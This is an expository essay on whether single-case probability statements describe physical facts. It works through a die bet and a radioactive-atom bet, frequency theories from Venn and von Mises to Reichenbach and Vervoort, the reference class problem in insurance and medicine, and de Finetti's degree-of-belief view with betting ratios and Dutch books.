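# Single-case probability statements and whether they describe physical facts

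## What it means to call a single bet risky

A single-case probability statement gives a probability to one particular event, such as this throw of a die, rain in one town tomorrow, or the decay of one radium atom within a year. Doctors, weather forecasters and physicists all make such statements and largely agree on how to calculate with them, but there is much less agreement on what the statements describe. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three concepts of probability: how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of certain systems that exists whatever anyone thinks. People have long disputed whether such a physical feature exists when an event happens only once, as in a single small bet.

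A player bets on one throw of a fair die. A six costs the player £100, and any other face wins £10. The die lands on two, and the player collects £10. A friend says the bet was risky.

The friend can back this up with a calculation. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible pay-offs, each multiplied by its probability:

(1/6 × −£100) + (5/6 × £10) = −£8.33

The expected loss of £8.33 is a weighted average, which no single throw can produce, and it changes considerably with the probability used. If the probability of a six were 1/2, the expected value would be −£45; at 1/11 it would be zero. With the probability at 1/6, a prize of £30 would turn the expected loss into an expected gain of £8.33, but many people would still call the bet risky because the £100 loss would be just as probable. Calling the bet risky therefore depends on both the stakes and a probability. The two parties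 agreed the stakes, but it is unclear what the 1/6 describes.

Mathematics does not determine that number. The standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability is negative, that the probability that one of the possible outcomes occurs is 1, and that the probability of getting either of two mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. If each face of a die has probability 1/6, then an even number has probability 3/6 and anything but a six has 5/6. But a loaded die with probability 1/2 for the six and 1/10 for each other face also satisfies the axioms. Hájek notes that quantities unrelated to probability satisfy them too, such as the shares of an object's mass in its different parts. A rule that assigns 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one also satisfies them. Under that rule, the probability of a six on the player's throw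 was 0, and the friend was wrong.

### The bare argument

Few people would accept that rule as an account of probability, but it is awkward to say which fact about the throw it leaves out. A short argument presses the point:

1. Either the die showed six or it did not. It did not.
2. "The probability of a six was 1/6" is compatible with a six and equally compatible with no six.
3. The result is weak evidence about which probability was correct. A throw without a six had probability 5/6 if the probability of a six was 1/6, and it still had probability 1/2 if the probability of a six was 1/2.
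4. So the statement does not report what happened on the throw.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), makes much the same case with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts the temperature, the wind speed and a 70 per cent probability of rain. Anyone can measure the first two the next day, but there is no "probability-ometer" for the third, because it either rains or stays dry. *Probability/ Randomness doesn't really exist* (2015) excerpts a New Scientist article in which the physicist David Deutsch starts from the same observation and concludes that probability statements "aren't factual assertions at all".

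The evidence in the third step is weak. The win was 5/3 times as probable on the hypothesis of 1/6 as on the hypothesis of 1/2, so someone who began evenly divided between the two would end up 62.5 per cent confident in 1/6. A single result can be stronger evidence against a more extreme hypothesis. The win rules out a die that always lands six, for example. What a single result can show also depends on what the observer had already ruled out. The physicist D. M. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* (2004), gives the example of a roulette wheel that is spun once and stops at 11. Taken alone, the spin gives no reason to think the wheel fair. But if the only wheels on the market are fair ones and trick ones that always stop at 10, the same spin shows that the wheel is fair.

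The argument's conclusion is also narrower than it may look, because a statement that doesn't report an outcome can still report another kind of fact. "The glass was fragile" is compatible with the glass breaking and with its surviving, yet it reports something about the glass. Anyone who wants to conclude from the fourth step that the friend's remark describes no physical fact must first rule out the other physical facts it might describe.

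Another objection is that it is unfair to single out probability in this way. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist (but it is useful to act like it does)* (2025), replied to Spiegelhalter that straight lines, angles and real numbers do not exist either. They belong to mathematical models, which people compare with the world and then improve. This is a fair point, but single-case probabilities still differ from angles in how they can be checked. A surveyor can measure a triangle on the ground and find how far the sum of its angles is from 180 degrees, but no comparable measurement shows how far one throw of a die was from 1/6.

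### The same bet on an atom

A further doubt about dice comes from classical mechanics, a deterministic theory in which the state of the world at one time fixes its state at all later times. The die's position, speed and spin as it left the hand, together with the state of the table and the air, already determined that it would show a two. Two centuries ago, Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew enough. He therefore took probability to be a way of reasoning from limited information, as Appleby recounts. On this view, the six was never going to come up, but the player did not know that.

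Basing the bet on an atom removes the need for that assumption. The half-life of an unstable atom is the time within which it has a probability of 1/2 of decaying. Physicists estimate the half-life by counting decays in large samples. An atom that survives one half-life has the same probability of decaying over the next, so the probability of surviving for *t* half-lives is 2 to the power −*t*, which is 5/6 when *t* is 0.263. The player now loses £100 if a particular atom decays within 0.263 half-lives and wins £10 if it does not. The bet lasts about 16 minutes for an atom with a half-life of one hour, and about 421 years for an atom of radium-226, whose half-life is 1,600 years. The expected value is still −£8.33.

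Quantum theory calculates the 1/6 from a number called an amplitude, which it assigns to each possible result. The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, equates the probability of a result with the squared size of its amplitude. On the usual textbook reading, the theory is stochastic, meaning that one of the possible results happens at random, with the probability given by the rule. Two atoms in exactly the same state can then behave differently, and no intelligence, however well informed, could predict which would decay.

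Spiegelhalter exempts the quantum world from his conclusion for this sort of reason. But the four steps apply to the atom almost word for word. It either decayed in the time allowed or did not, 1/6 is compatible with both, and its survival is evidence just as weak as the two on the die. The four steps do not require determinism, but they do require one definite result. In the many-worlds theory, one of the deterministic versions of quantum theory, both results occur, so even the first step needs rewording. Determinism matters at the next stage, when one asks what else the friend's remark might report. If the exact state of the die and its surroundings made a two inevitable, it is hard to see how that state could also have had a one-in-six tendency to produce a six. On the textbook reading of quantum theory, there is no such obstacle for the atom.

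### What else the remark might report

There are five main candidates for what would make it true that the six had a probability of 1/6.

- A series of throws. The statement is true if sixes make up a sixth of the throws in some class of similar cases. That share is a relative frequency, and the class in which someone counts it is the reference class. It might contain every throw of this die, every throw of any die, or only throws made by this player, and the shares need not agree.
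- The set-up, meaning the die together with the manner of throwing it, or the atom in its trap. The statement is true if this arrangement had a tendency of a certain strength to produce a six, on this occasion, even if nobody ever throws the die again. Philosophers call such a tendency a propensity.
- The whole pattern of events. The 1/6 belongs to the best compact summary of everything that happens in the history of the world, and it applies to this throw because the summary covers throws of this kind.
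- Someone's credence, which is a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The remark then tells us about the friend, or about the player, or about how confident a sensible person with their information would have been.
- Advice. The friend is recommending that the player turn down such bets, and a recommendation can be good or bad without describing anything.

A probability of any of the first three kinds would be a feature of the world, independent of anyone's beliefs. Such a probability is usually called a chance, especially when it applies to a single event.

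Credence can easily differ from chance. Spiegelhalter flips a coin in front of an audience, looks at it, covers it and asks people for their probability that it is heads. After some hesitation, most of them say "50–50", although nothing random is left to happen and he knows the answer. Similarly, if a player rolled a die under a cup and a friend looked and saw a number other than six, the friend's credence in a six would be 0 while the player's would still be 1/6.

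The simplest version of the credence reading has difficulty explaining the past tense in "the bet was risky". By the time the friend says this, both the friend and the player know that the die showed a two, and neither has any credence left in a six. The friend must be talking about an earlier state of belief, or about the belief that the evidence warranted at the time. Appleby gives a similar example, in which Alice buys one ticket in a lottery of a million and wins. Her win is a fact about the lottery, and it does not refute the judgement that she could not reasonably have expected to win, because that judgement is about what it would have been reasonable for her to think. If "the bet was risky" is a judgement of this kind, the player cannot refute it by pointing to the £10.

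Bertrand Russell's *Probability and Fact* (1930), printed in The Atlantic Monthly as "Heads or Tails", gives a reason for tying probability to evidence in this way. Suppose one knows only that a man lives in the British Isles. There is a definite probability that his name is William Williams. Learning that he lives in Wales should raise that probability considerably, but the earlier figure was correct relative to the earlier data. Russell argued that, given enough data, any statement is certainly true or certainly false, and he agreed with the economist John Maynard Keynes that a proposition has a probability only in relation to certain premises. The example also has a physical side, because each figure is the share of men with that name in an actual population. Russell's argument shows that one has to say which data one is using, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting number describes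 the population or one's knowledge.

### From one throw to six hundred

The series of throws is the most obvious of the five candidates for a physical fact, because anyone can count sixes. The mathematics of repeated trials also appears to support it.

Two events are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. If throws of the die are independent, two sixes in a row have probability 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. In 600 independent throws the expected number of sixes is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from 100, is the square root of 600 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 9. The probability of a count between 82 and 118 is roughly 95 per cent. A player who took the friend's "risky" bet 600 times would lose £5,000 on average. The player would finish ahead only if 54 or fewer sixes came up, which has a probability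 of less than one in a million.

As the die is thrown more times, the number of sixes tends to stray further from its expected value, but the relative frequency of sixes tends to get closer to 1/6. The standard deviation of the relative frequency is about 1.5 percentage points for 600 throws and 0.15 for 60,000. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the relative frequency differs from 1/6 by more than any fixed margin, however small, approaches zero as the number of throws increases.

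Much of this depends on independence. If every later throw of a die repeated the first, the expected number of sixes in 600 throws would still be 100, but the probability of seeing none would be 5/6. For independent throws, that probability is (5/6)^600, or about 3 in 10^48.

That number is very small but larger than zero, so the second step of the bare argument applies again. A probability of 1/6 on each throw is compatible with no sixes in 600 throws, 600 sixes, and every sequence in between. The law of large numbers does not turn the probability into a frequency, because it assumes a probability for each throw and its conclusion is a probability for the series. The third step is much weaker here, because a run of 600 throws with 100 sixes is about 10^63 times as probable if a six has probability 1/6 as it is if a six has probability 1/2. Long series are therefore excellent evidence about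 probabilities, which is one reason to suspect that a probability is something other than the series itself.

An event cannot be treated as impossible just because its probability is as low as 3 in 10^48. Russell's essay explains why. "Nobody knows what is meant by saying that an event is improbable", he wrote, and he pointed out that wildly improbable things happen at every moment. Someone hails a taxi and its number is 102348, or a man's height turns out to be 5 feet 10.321 inches. Any actual occurrence is improbable if it is described accurately enough, and people are astonished only when it remains improbable under a vague description, as with a man over twenty feet tall. The same is true of the die. Any exact sequence of 600 results, however ordinary, has a probability of about 1 in 10^467, far smaller than the probability of throwing no sixes. A rule that nothing so improbable ever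 happens would therefore exclude every possible result. Someone who tests a die by counting its sixes has already decided which descriptions matter, and that decision does not follow from the probabilities alone.

Russell found neither of the theories he knew satisfactory. He thought Keynes had evaded the problem by treating probability as an indefinable relation between premises and conclusion. The theory that identifies probabilities with frequencies seemed adequate to him wherever exact numbers are available, as in life insurance, physics and bookmaking. But it gave no reason why a rational person should act on the greater probability when certainty is out of reach, and a player deciding whether to accept one throw at these stakes needs such a reason.

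## Frequency theories, from Venn to the present

Frequentists accept the bare argument and agree that nothing about a single throw corresponds to the number 1/6. They look for the fact in a series of throws instead. The English logician John Venn wrote the first book-length account of this kind, *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Venn was interested in series whose members vary unpredictably but whose totals hardly vary. Nobody can predict whether the next baby born in a city will be a boy, but the share of boys among many thousands of births stays nearly the same from year to year. For Venn, the probability of a male birth is that share.

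Venn also saw a difficulty when one person belongs to groups with different frequencies. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption, and a doctor has to advise a consumptive Englishman. Both figures can be correct, since they describe different groups, but they support opposite advice. On Venn's definition, the patient has no probability of his own that the doctor could use to choose between them.

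### Von Mises's collectives

The mathematician Richard von Mises began to turn this idea into an exact theory in 1919. In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he said that the only aim of probability theory is to describe repeated events and mass phenomena, much as the theory of electricity describes electrical phenomena. He refused to apply it to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a myth, because that question concerns an isolated fact.

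The theory's basic object is the collective (*Kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions. The first is that relative frequencies have limits. If *s* is the number of sixes in the first *n* throws of a die, the relative frequency *s*/*n* must approach a fixed number *p* as *n* grows. For any margin, however small, *s*/*n* eventually comes within that margin of *p* and stays there. The limit *p* is, by definition, the probability of a six in that collective.

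The other condition is randomness. If a die shows a six on every sixth throw and at no other time, its sixes have a limiting frequency of 1/6, but a gambler who noticed the pattern could bet on every sixth throw and never lose. To exclude such sequences, von Mises required the limit to stay the same under every "place selection". A place selection is a rule for keeping some throws and discarding the rest, based only on a throw's position in the sequence and the results before it. Examples are "keep the throws that follow a six" and "keep the prime-numbered throws". Von Mises cited the failure of gambling systems as evidence for this condition.

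Randomness also accounts for the multiplication rule. A sixth of all throws are sixes, and by the second condition a sixth of the throws that follow a six are sixes too. Two sixes in a row therefore have a limiting frequency of 1/36. Von Mises held that every problem in probability consists of working out the limiting frequencies in derived sequences from the given frequencies in the original ones. For example, someone who wins 5/6 of single throws will win about 93 per cent of best-of-three matches, since (5/6)³ + 3 × (5/6)² × (1/6) ≈ 0.93.

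Critics doubted that collectives could exist. If any rule counts as a place selection, some rule will pick out exactly the sixes, and the limiting frequency of sixes will change to 1. The mathematicians Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland answered this by proving that, for any countable list of place selections, there are infinitely many sequences whose limits survive all of them. The theory is therefore consistent once such a list is fixed. Jean Ville still found the collective inadequate and invented martingales, a mathematical model of betting strategies, to improve on it, as Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*. His work eventually led to the theory of algorithmic randomness. By then most mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's simpler axioms, but those axioms leave open what a probability is, and von Mises's definition is one answer.

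### Why Mr X has no probability of dying

Von Mises used life insurance to show what his definition implies for individuals (Yap, 2022, *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now*). Among men who took out insurance before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium, the fraction who died in their forty-first year was 0.011. Von Mises accepted 0.011 as an estimate of a probability for the group, but he called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X, a forty-year-old member, had a probability of 0.011 of dying within the year.

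Von Mises argued that Mr X belongs to many groups, and that the fraction changes if one includes similar women or counts only married men. He did not think that adding more of Mr X's characteristics would lead to the correct figure, because the process ends only when Mr X is the sole remaining member. A blogger objects in *von Mises* (2014) that a description which only one living man satisfies could still apply to any number of possible men. On this view, we stop narrowing the group because we run out of data, and there would be a figure for the narrow description if we had enough men to observe. This is a good objection, but it depends on imaginary people.

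The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that von Mises did not need the argument that Mr X belongs to many groups. Broad (1937), in *Critical Notices*, pointed out that if "probability" means a limiting frequency in a collective, it follows that no single event has a probability. It makes sense to ask for the probability of a six with a certain die, but not for the probability that the person now holding the die will throw a six "on this occasion". Mr X's membership in many groups shows something weaker, because someone who already believes in single-case probabilities can accept it and say that each probability is relative to certain data, as Russell did with the man who might be called William Williams.

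For von Mises, the friend's remark about the bet is meaningless if it is about that throw alone. The friend could say instead that sixes have a limiting frequency of 1/6 among throws of this die, and that anyone who keeps taking the bet will lose an average of £8.33 each time. Those claims are about the physical world, and long experience with dice supports them. On this view, the player's own bet was risky only in the sense that it was one of a losing series.

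Although von Mises defined probability as a property of a series, he also wrote that the probability of a six is a physical property of a die, like its weight or its thermal conductivity. Broad found this highly questionable, and *Roots of Randomness*, a study of von Mises's definition, observes that no such property appears in the definition. A die has its weight even when no one is throwing it. If it has its probability then too, the probability is a feature of the die that explains the frequency, which is closer to what philosophers now call a long-run propensity.

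### Reichenbach's posits

People still have to decide about single cases. An insurer can think about thousands of policies, but Mr X has to decide whether to buy one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, tried to address such decisions in *The Theory of Probability*, published in German in 1935 and in English in 1949. He agreed that a probability is a limiting frequency and that a single event does not literally have one. But he held that a person can still make a posit, treating a statement as true without knowing whether it is, as a gambler does when betting on a horse. The relevant frequency supplies a rating for the posit. Reichenbach thought a single-case probability had only a fictitious meaning, transferred from the class to the event.

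In the die bet, the player can posit that there will be no six. This posit has a rating of 5/6, and someone who makes it on every throw will be right five times in six. "No six" is the best available guess, but a player who takes the bet each time because of it loses money, since the rating is below the 10/11 needed to break even. The friend's remark can then mean that the player relied on a posit whose rating was too low for the stakes.

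This is more useful than von Mises's refusal to discuss the single throw, and it partly answers Russell's complaint that the frequency theory gives no reason to act on the greater probability, because the policy does better in the long run. But a player who bets only once in a lifetime has no long run. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already described an extreme case in 1878. A person must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and one black, the other with 25 black and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Everyone would choose the mostly red pack, even though there is no second draw. Peirce concluded that a rational person must care about the whole community's draws, which seems an odd explanation for such an obvious choice.

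### The reference class problem

Reichenbach still had to say which class supplies the rating. His advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Some invented records for the die show how much depends on this:

| Class | Throws | Sixes | Share of sixes | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All throws of this die | 6,000 | 1,000 | 16.7% | −£8.33 |
| This player's throws of it | 200 | 16 | 8% | +£1.20 |
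| This player's left-handed throws of it | 5 | 1 | 20% | −£12.00 |

If the player threw with the left hand, the throw belongs to all three classes. The bet was bad by the first line, slightly favourable by the second and worst by the third. Reichenbach's advice rules out the last class because five throws are too few, but "reliable" has no exact boundary, and where someone draws it depends on how much error they will tolerate. The rating therefore depends partly on what records are available. If a casino employee finds a box of old score sheets, the rating for last night's throw may change without any change in the throw itself.

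Von Mises's randomness condition doesn't help here. A place selection may use only a throw's position and the results before it, so it can't select throws by player or by hand. The sequence of all throws could therefore be a collective even if one regular player threw far fewer sixes than the others.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon later proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant property would divide it into parts with different frequencies. Whether a class is homogeneous depends on the world and not on the records. If a die obeys classical mechanics, though, its position, speed and spin settle the result, so the share of sixes in a homogeneous class is 0 or 1. For the player's throw it was 0. By contrast, on the usual textbook reading of quantum theory, two radium-226 atoms in the same state have no hidden difference, so the class of all such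 atoms is homogeneous, and the frequency of decay in a given period lies between 0 and 1. The reference class problem is thus much less serious for the atom than for the die, although the frequency still belongs to the class and not to any single atom.

The problem arises in medicine. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, and added that the risk is different for each woman. That remark is hard to reconcile with a frequency reading, on which 87 per cent is the share of some class of carriers who develop the disease, and so is the same for every woman in the class.

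Suppose a clinic has followed 1,000 carriers, of whom 870, or 87 per cent, fell ill. Of the 800 with an affected close relative, 720 fell ill, or 90 per cent. Of the other 200, 150 did, or 75 per cent. A new patient has no affected relative, so her doctor lowers her probability of illness from 87 per cent to 75. She is also unusually young, and the clinic has seen only six such patients without affected relatives, three of whom fell ill. Quoting 50 per cent would take more of the patient's circumstances into account, but a single different outcome among the six would have changed that figure by 17 percentage points. The doctor has to balance relevance against quantity of data, and no frequency determines how she should do so.

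Dawid calls these theories "groupist", because they make probability an attribute of groups, and concludes that nobody can derive an individual's risk from them in an entirely satisfactory way. He also tries the reverse, starting from individual risks and working out what they imply about frequencies in groups. This gives essentially unique values for the individual risks, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. He still thinks the concept of individual risk can be useful in practice to people who know its pitfalls. A patient deciding about surgery can reasonably use the 75 per cent figure, but she should know that it describes 200 other women.

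### Frequencies in actual series

So far "the frequency" has meant both the frequency among events that really happen, which actual frequentists use, and the frequency there would be if the trials went on forever, which hypothetical frequentists use. Hájek has published fifteen arguments against each position, and the strongest arguments against one are quite different from the strongest against the other.

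Actual frequencies are physical, but they often have the wrong values. If someone makes a coin, tosses it once and melts it down, the relative frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however symmetrical the coin was. With three tosses it cannot be 1/2. Likewise, if the player's throw was the only one anybody ever made with that die, the frequency of sixes was 0, and the bet could not have lost. More trials reduce the error without removing it. An atom's probability of surviving half a half-life is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.7071, which is irrational, so no finite collection of atoms can have exactly that share of survivors.

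The obvious remedy of counting all coins or all dice requires choosing a reference class again. It also leaves a problem that Hájek raises, which is that a thousand tosses of a coin are also a single trial of a different experiment, that of tossing the coin a thousand times. If nobody repeats that experiment, the exact sequence that occurred has a frequency of 1 among its trials, though few people would say that it was bound to occur.

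Actual frequentists also cannot distinguish the evidence for a probability from the probability itself. If 600 throws produce 94 sixes, a statistician will normally say that the die may well be fair and have fallen slightly short of the expected 100 by luck. Someone who identifies the probability with the frequency in that series has to say that it was exactly 94/600 and that luck played no part in the total.

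### Frequencies in imaginary series

Von Mises avoided these results by defining probability with infinite sequences. He knew that every real sequence is finite, but answered that geometry uses infinite straight lines even though real ones are finite too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a short piece of a straight line is already nearly straight, whereas the beginning of a sequence need not resemble its limit. If 600 sixes in a row are added to the start of an ordinary sequence of die throws, the relative frequency of sixes is still 24 per cent after another 6,000 throws with the usual share of sixes. After 600,000 it is 16.75 per cent, and the limit is exactly 1/6. Any finite run is compatible with any limit, so observing only finite runs can't establish what the limit is.

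The limit also depends on the order of the results. An infinite sequence of die throws in which the limiting frequency of sixes is 1/6 contains infinitely many sixes and infinitely many other results. Rearranging the same throws so that sixes alternate with other results changes the limit to 1/2. Dawid says that the trials must therefore have a definite sequence, such as their order in time. Hájek replies with the example of coin tosses on a train that shunts backwards and forwards along an east-west track. Listing the results by place from west to east may give a different limit from listing them by time, and it is unclear why time should have priority. A less contrived example is a lump of radium whose atoms a physicist checks all together after 0.263 half-lives, to see which have decayed. The atoms have no natural order in which to take a limit.

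A third difficulty is that no infinite series exists. A die, for example, would eventually wear smooth. The claim has to be that if someone could throw it forever without wear, the frequency of sixes would approach 1/6. But if the throws are really random, an endless run of sixes is also possible, so it is hard to see how there could be a fact about which sequence would have occurred. Von Mises himself rejected the weaker claim that the limit would *almost certainly* be 1/6. "Almost certainly" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, which depends on the measure chosen. Under one common measure for sequences with two alternatives (here, six and not six), the limiting frequency of sixes for a fair die is almost certain to be 1/2. To get 1/6, one has to put 1/6 into the measure, and then the definition of probability contains a probability.

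The difficulty is worse for events with no obvious series. Dawid's example is the correlation, in a statistical model, between the noon temperatures in Greenwich and New York on one particular day. Some frequentists would interpret it as an average over repetitions of the Earth's whole weather history, which Dawid finds closer to science fiction than to science. He compares it with the many-worlds theory, where counting branches may seem to offer a real population, though nobody in this branch could observe it. Even mortality figures fit the frequency theory badly. Broad remarked that each man can die only once and that only a finite number of Englishmen turn forty in a given year, so extending the series to infinity is harder to justify than it is for a die. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises conceded that death statistics are not themselves collectives and need further analysis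 to reduce them to collectives.

### Can people be wrong about a single event?

The dispute has had practical consequences in psychology. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda that suggested she was a feminist and not a bank teller. When asked to rank several statements by probability, most people ranked Linda being a feminist bank teller above her being a bank teller. Since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, Tversky and Kahneman classed the answer as a fallacy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that for a frequentist, probability theory does not apply to single events such as Linda's having a certain job, so an answer about Linda cannot violate it. He also argued that people reason much better when asked how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers.

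Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that even if nobody can give a particular patient an exact probability of survival, the patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people, they said, would regard this as true and its denial as a mistake. A frequentist can agree. In every class that contains the patient, the share who die within a week is no larger than the share who die within a year. Likewise, no class of people contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. These rankings do not depend on the choice of class, so putting the two statements about Linda in the wrong order is a mistake even if neither has a unique probability.

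Gigerenzer also made a more modest argument about communication. Peter Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, describes the example of a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that they had a 30 to 50 per cent probability of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. Patients were less anxious when the psychiatrist said instead that three to five of every ten patients experience a problem. Gigerenzer blamed the misunderstanding on the missing reference class. Vranas accepted that the first statement was easy to misunderstand, but denied that this showed a flaw in the concept of single-case probability. He argued that only frequencies need a reference class, so the statement is complete without one if the psychiatrist means a degree of confidence or a chance belonging to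 that patient.

Vranas compared two possibilities to show that the chance reading differs from the frequency reading. In one, each patient has a mechanism that Prozac has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of triggering. In the other, three to five of every ten patients have a mechanism that Prozac always triggers, and the rest have none, so each patient's chance of being affected is 0 or 1. A doctor who counted affected patients could find the same share in either case. If Vranas is right that the cases differ, the share leaves out a physical fact about the individual. A strict frequentist must answer that the difference lies in further frequencies, such as how often the drug affects the same patient over repeated doses.

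Vranas also noted that Gigerenzer explicitly rejected the view that only frequency probabilities are legitimate, so Gigerenzer could not use that view to dismiss every judgement about Linda. This left the empirical question of how people understand the word "probable". If they meant "plausible as a story", their ranking might not express their confidence. Vranas replied that their confidence ought to obey the conjunction rule whatever they meant by the word. This seems right, and it does not require assuming that "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" describes a fact about Linda.

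### A frequency account from 2026

Frequentism has fewer defenders among philosophers than it once had, but Louis Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, argues that philosophers gave up von Mises's central idea too easily. Vervoort drops the infinite collective and the randomness condition. A set-up has probabilities if an experimenter can repeat it under the same conditions and the relative frequency of each outcome eventually stays within a stated margin of some constant. The probability of an outcome is its relative frequency in a series long enough for this to happen, and is always defined only to within that margin. The conditions include the object itself, whatever starts the process and whatever registers the result. For a die, these are the die, the throwing hand and the table; for an unstable nucleus, they are the nucleus and an environment with a stable temperature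 and pressure.

Vervoort's example of oil droplets bouncing across a vibrating film of oil shows why the emphasis on conditions is helpful. Physicists can measure stable frequencies for where a droplet goes, but only after adjusting the vibration, the droplet's size and the viscosity to within narrow ranges. Outside those ranges there may be no stable frequency, and Vervoort says that there is then no probability either. The number of patients in a hospital ward may also lack a stable frequency, because a new vaccine can change the pattern before anyone has enough data.

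The finite margin removes the problem about order and the need for irrational frequencies, but a fair die can still produce a frequency outside the margin by chance. Vervoort says that the margin is typically of the order of 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials, which is about 0.04 for 600 throws. By the ordinary calculation, slightly under 1 per cent of such series with a fair die will end up further than that from 1/6. When this happens, Vervoort advises looking for a change in the conditions. That is sensible, but there may have been no change, and to judge whether there was, the experimenter has to ask how probable such a series would be with a fair die. Vervoort quotes Kolmogorov as saying that one can be "practically certain" that frequencies will be close to probabilities, but that phrase is difficult to explain without using probability again.

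Vervoort also answers Hájek's complaint that frequentists have "left empiricism behind" by appealing to trials that nobody carries out. He replies that physics is full of such appeals. For example, textbooks define the electric field at a point as the force that would act on a small charge if it were there. But the laws of electricity determine that force, whereas if the textbook reading of quantum theory is right, the laws do not determine which of 600 atoms would decay, or exactly how many.

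Vervoort conjectures that the definition covers everything that probability theory describes accurately, which has to include quantum events. It is more doubtful that the definition covers a *single* quantum event. He writes that probability is "not a property of individual objects or events per se" but of repeatable experiments. The player who bets on one atom can learn from the definition that about a sixth of such atoms would decay in the time allowed. Von Mises could offer the same information, and he had already classed measurements on single particles as members of collectives.

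Physicists have detected only a handful of atoms of oganesson, the heaviest known element, and each decayed in about a thousandth of a second. That is far too few decays for a frequency to stabilize. Vervoort can still give such an atom a probability of decay, because he requires only that the experiment be possible in principle, and he accepts indirect verification through a theory. But the series that defines this probability has never taken place. If it is true that a long series would have a certain frequency, something about those few atoms and the laws they obey must make it true, and a definition in terms of frequencies does not specify what.

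## Probability as degree of belief, from de Finetti onward

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that a die or an atom has any property that could make a probability statement true. "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", he wrote in the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the preface with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*. De Finetti classed belief in objective probabilities with belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. He didn't want people to stop using probabilities, but he thought that a probability was some person's credence, and that anyone who looked for it in the die was mistaking their own uncertainty for a feature of the object.

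For de Finetti, determinism makes no difference, and the 1/6 in the bet on the die has the same status as the 1/6 in the bet on the atom. He pointed out that someone who has to guess the digits in a table is in the same position whether the digits are random or are the 2,001st to 3,000th decimals of π, which anyone could in principle calculate. The statistician Harold Jeffreys disagreed about such cases, holding that the 10,000th digit of *e* does not have a probability of 0.1 of being a 5, because mathematics already settles whether it is. Wagenmakers asks why one should have to take all of mathematics into account for the digit but not all of physics for the toss of a coin.

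### Measuring a belief with a bet

A person can have a credence about a single throw without any series of throws, but measuring that credence requires a method. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, used betting. Suppose someone will pay 30 liras for a ticket that returns 100 liras if a certain event happens, and will just as readily sell such a ticket for 30. Their betting ratio for the event is 0.30, which de Finetti took as a measure of their credence.

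The person stating the odds must be willing to take either side of the bet. Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, compares this to asking a dealer the value of a share without revealing whether one wants to buy or sell, so that the dealer can't shade the price and has to state an honest opinion. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached much the same idea in 1926, independently of de Finetti. He remarked that people are betting all their lives, since whenever we go to the station, for example, we bet that a train will run.

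The player who stood to win £10 or lose £100 on the die had in effect sold, for £10, a ticket that would pay £110 on a six. The price was 1/11 of the pay-off, so if the player cared only about the money, their credence in a six was at most 1/11. At the friend's credence of 1/6, the ticket was worth £18.33, which exceeds the price by £8.33, the expected loss the friend calculated. On this reading, the friend who calls the bet risky is valuing the player's ticket using the friend's own credence.

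Bets measure belief imperfectly, because people may dislike gambling or mind losing £100 more than they would enjoy gaining it. Ramsey tried to measure stakes by how much people value them, while Gillies prefers sums of money that are small but large enough to make people think. In his last papers, de Finetti turned from bets to scoring rules. Under one such rule, a forecaster pays a fine equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects a fine of 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.25 for announcing 0.9. The expected fine is lowest when the forecaster announces their actual credence.

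Even if probabilities are degrees of belief, some forecasts are better than others. De Finetti used to have his students give betting ratios for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football, nearly always did best.

### The Dutch book argument

If someone's betting ratios break the rules of probability, an opponent can make a Dutch book, a combination of bets on which the person loses whatever happens. De Finetti's example is a contest that ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Each result has a ticket that pays 100 liras if that result occurs. If the person's ratios are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, the opponent buys all three tickets for 90 liras and is certain to collect 100. If they are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent sells the three tickets for 110 liras and has to pay out only 100. Only ratios that add up to 1 avoid both losses. Bets that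 both sides call off when some condition fails give a similar argument for the multiplication rule.

Gillies also proves the converse, that betting ratios which obey the axioms never expose a person to a Dutch book. The opponent's expected gain, calculated from the person's own ratios, is zero, so the opponent cannot gain in every case. Ratios that are safe in this way are called coherent.

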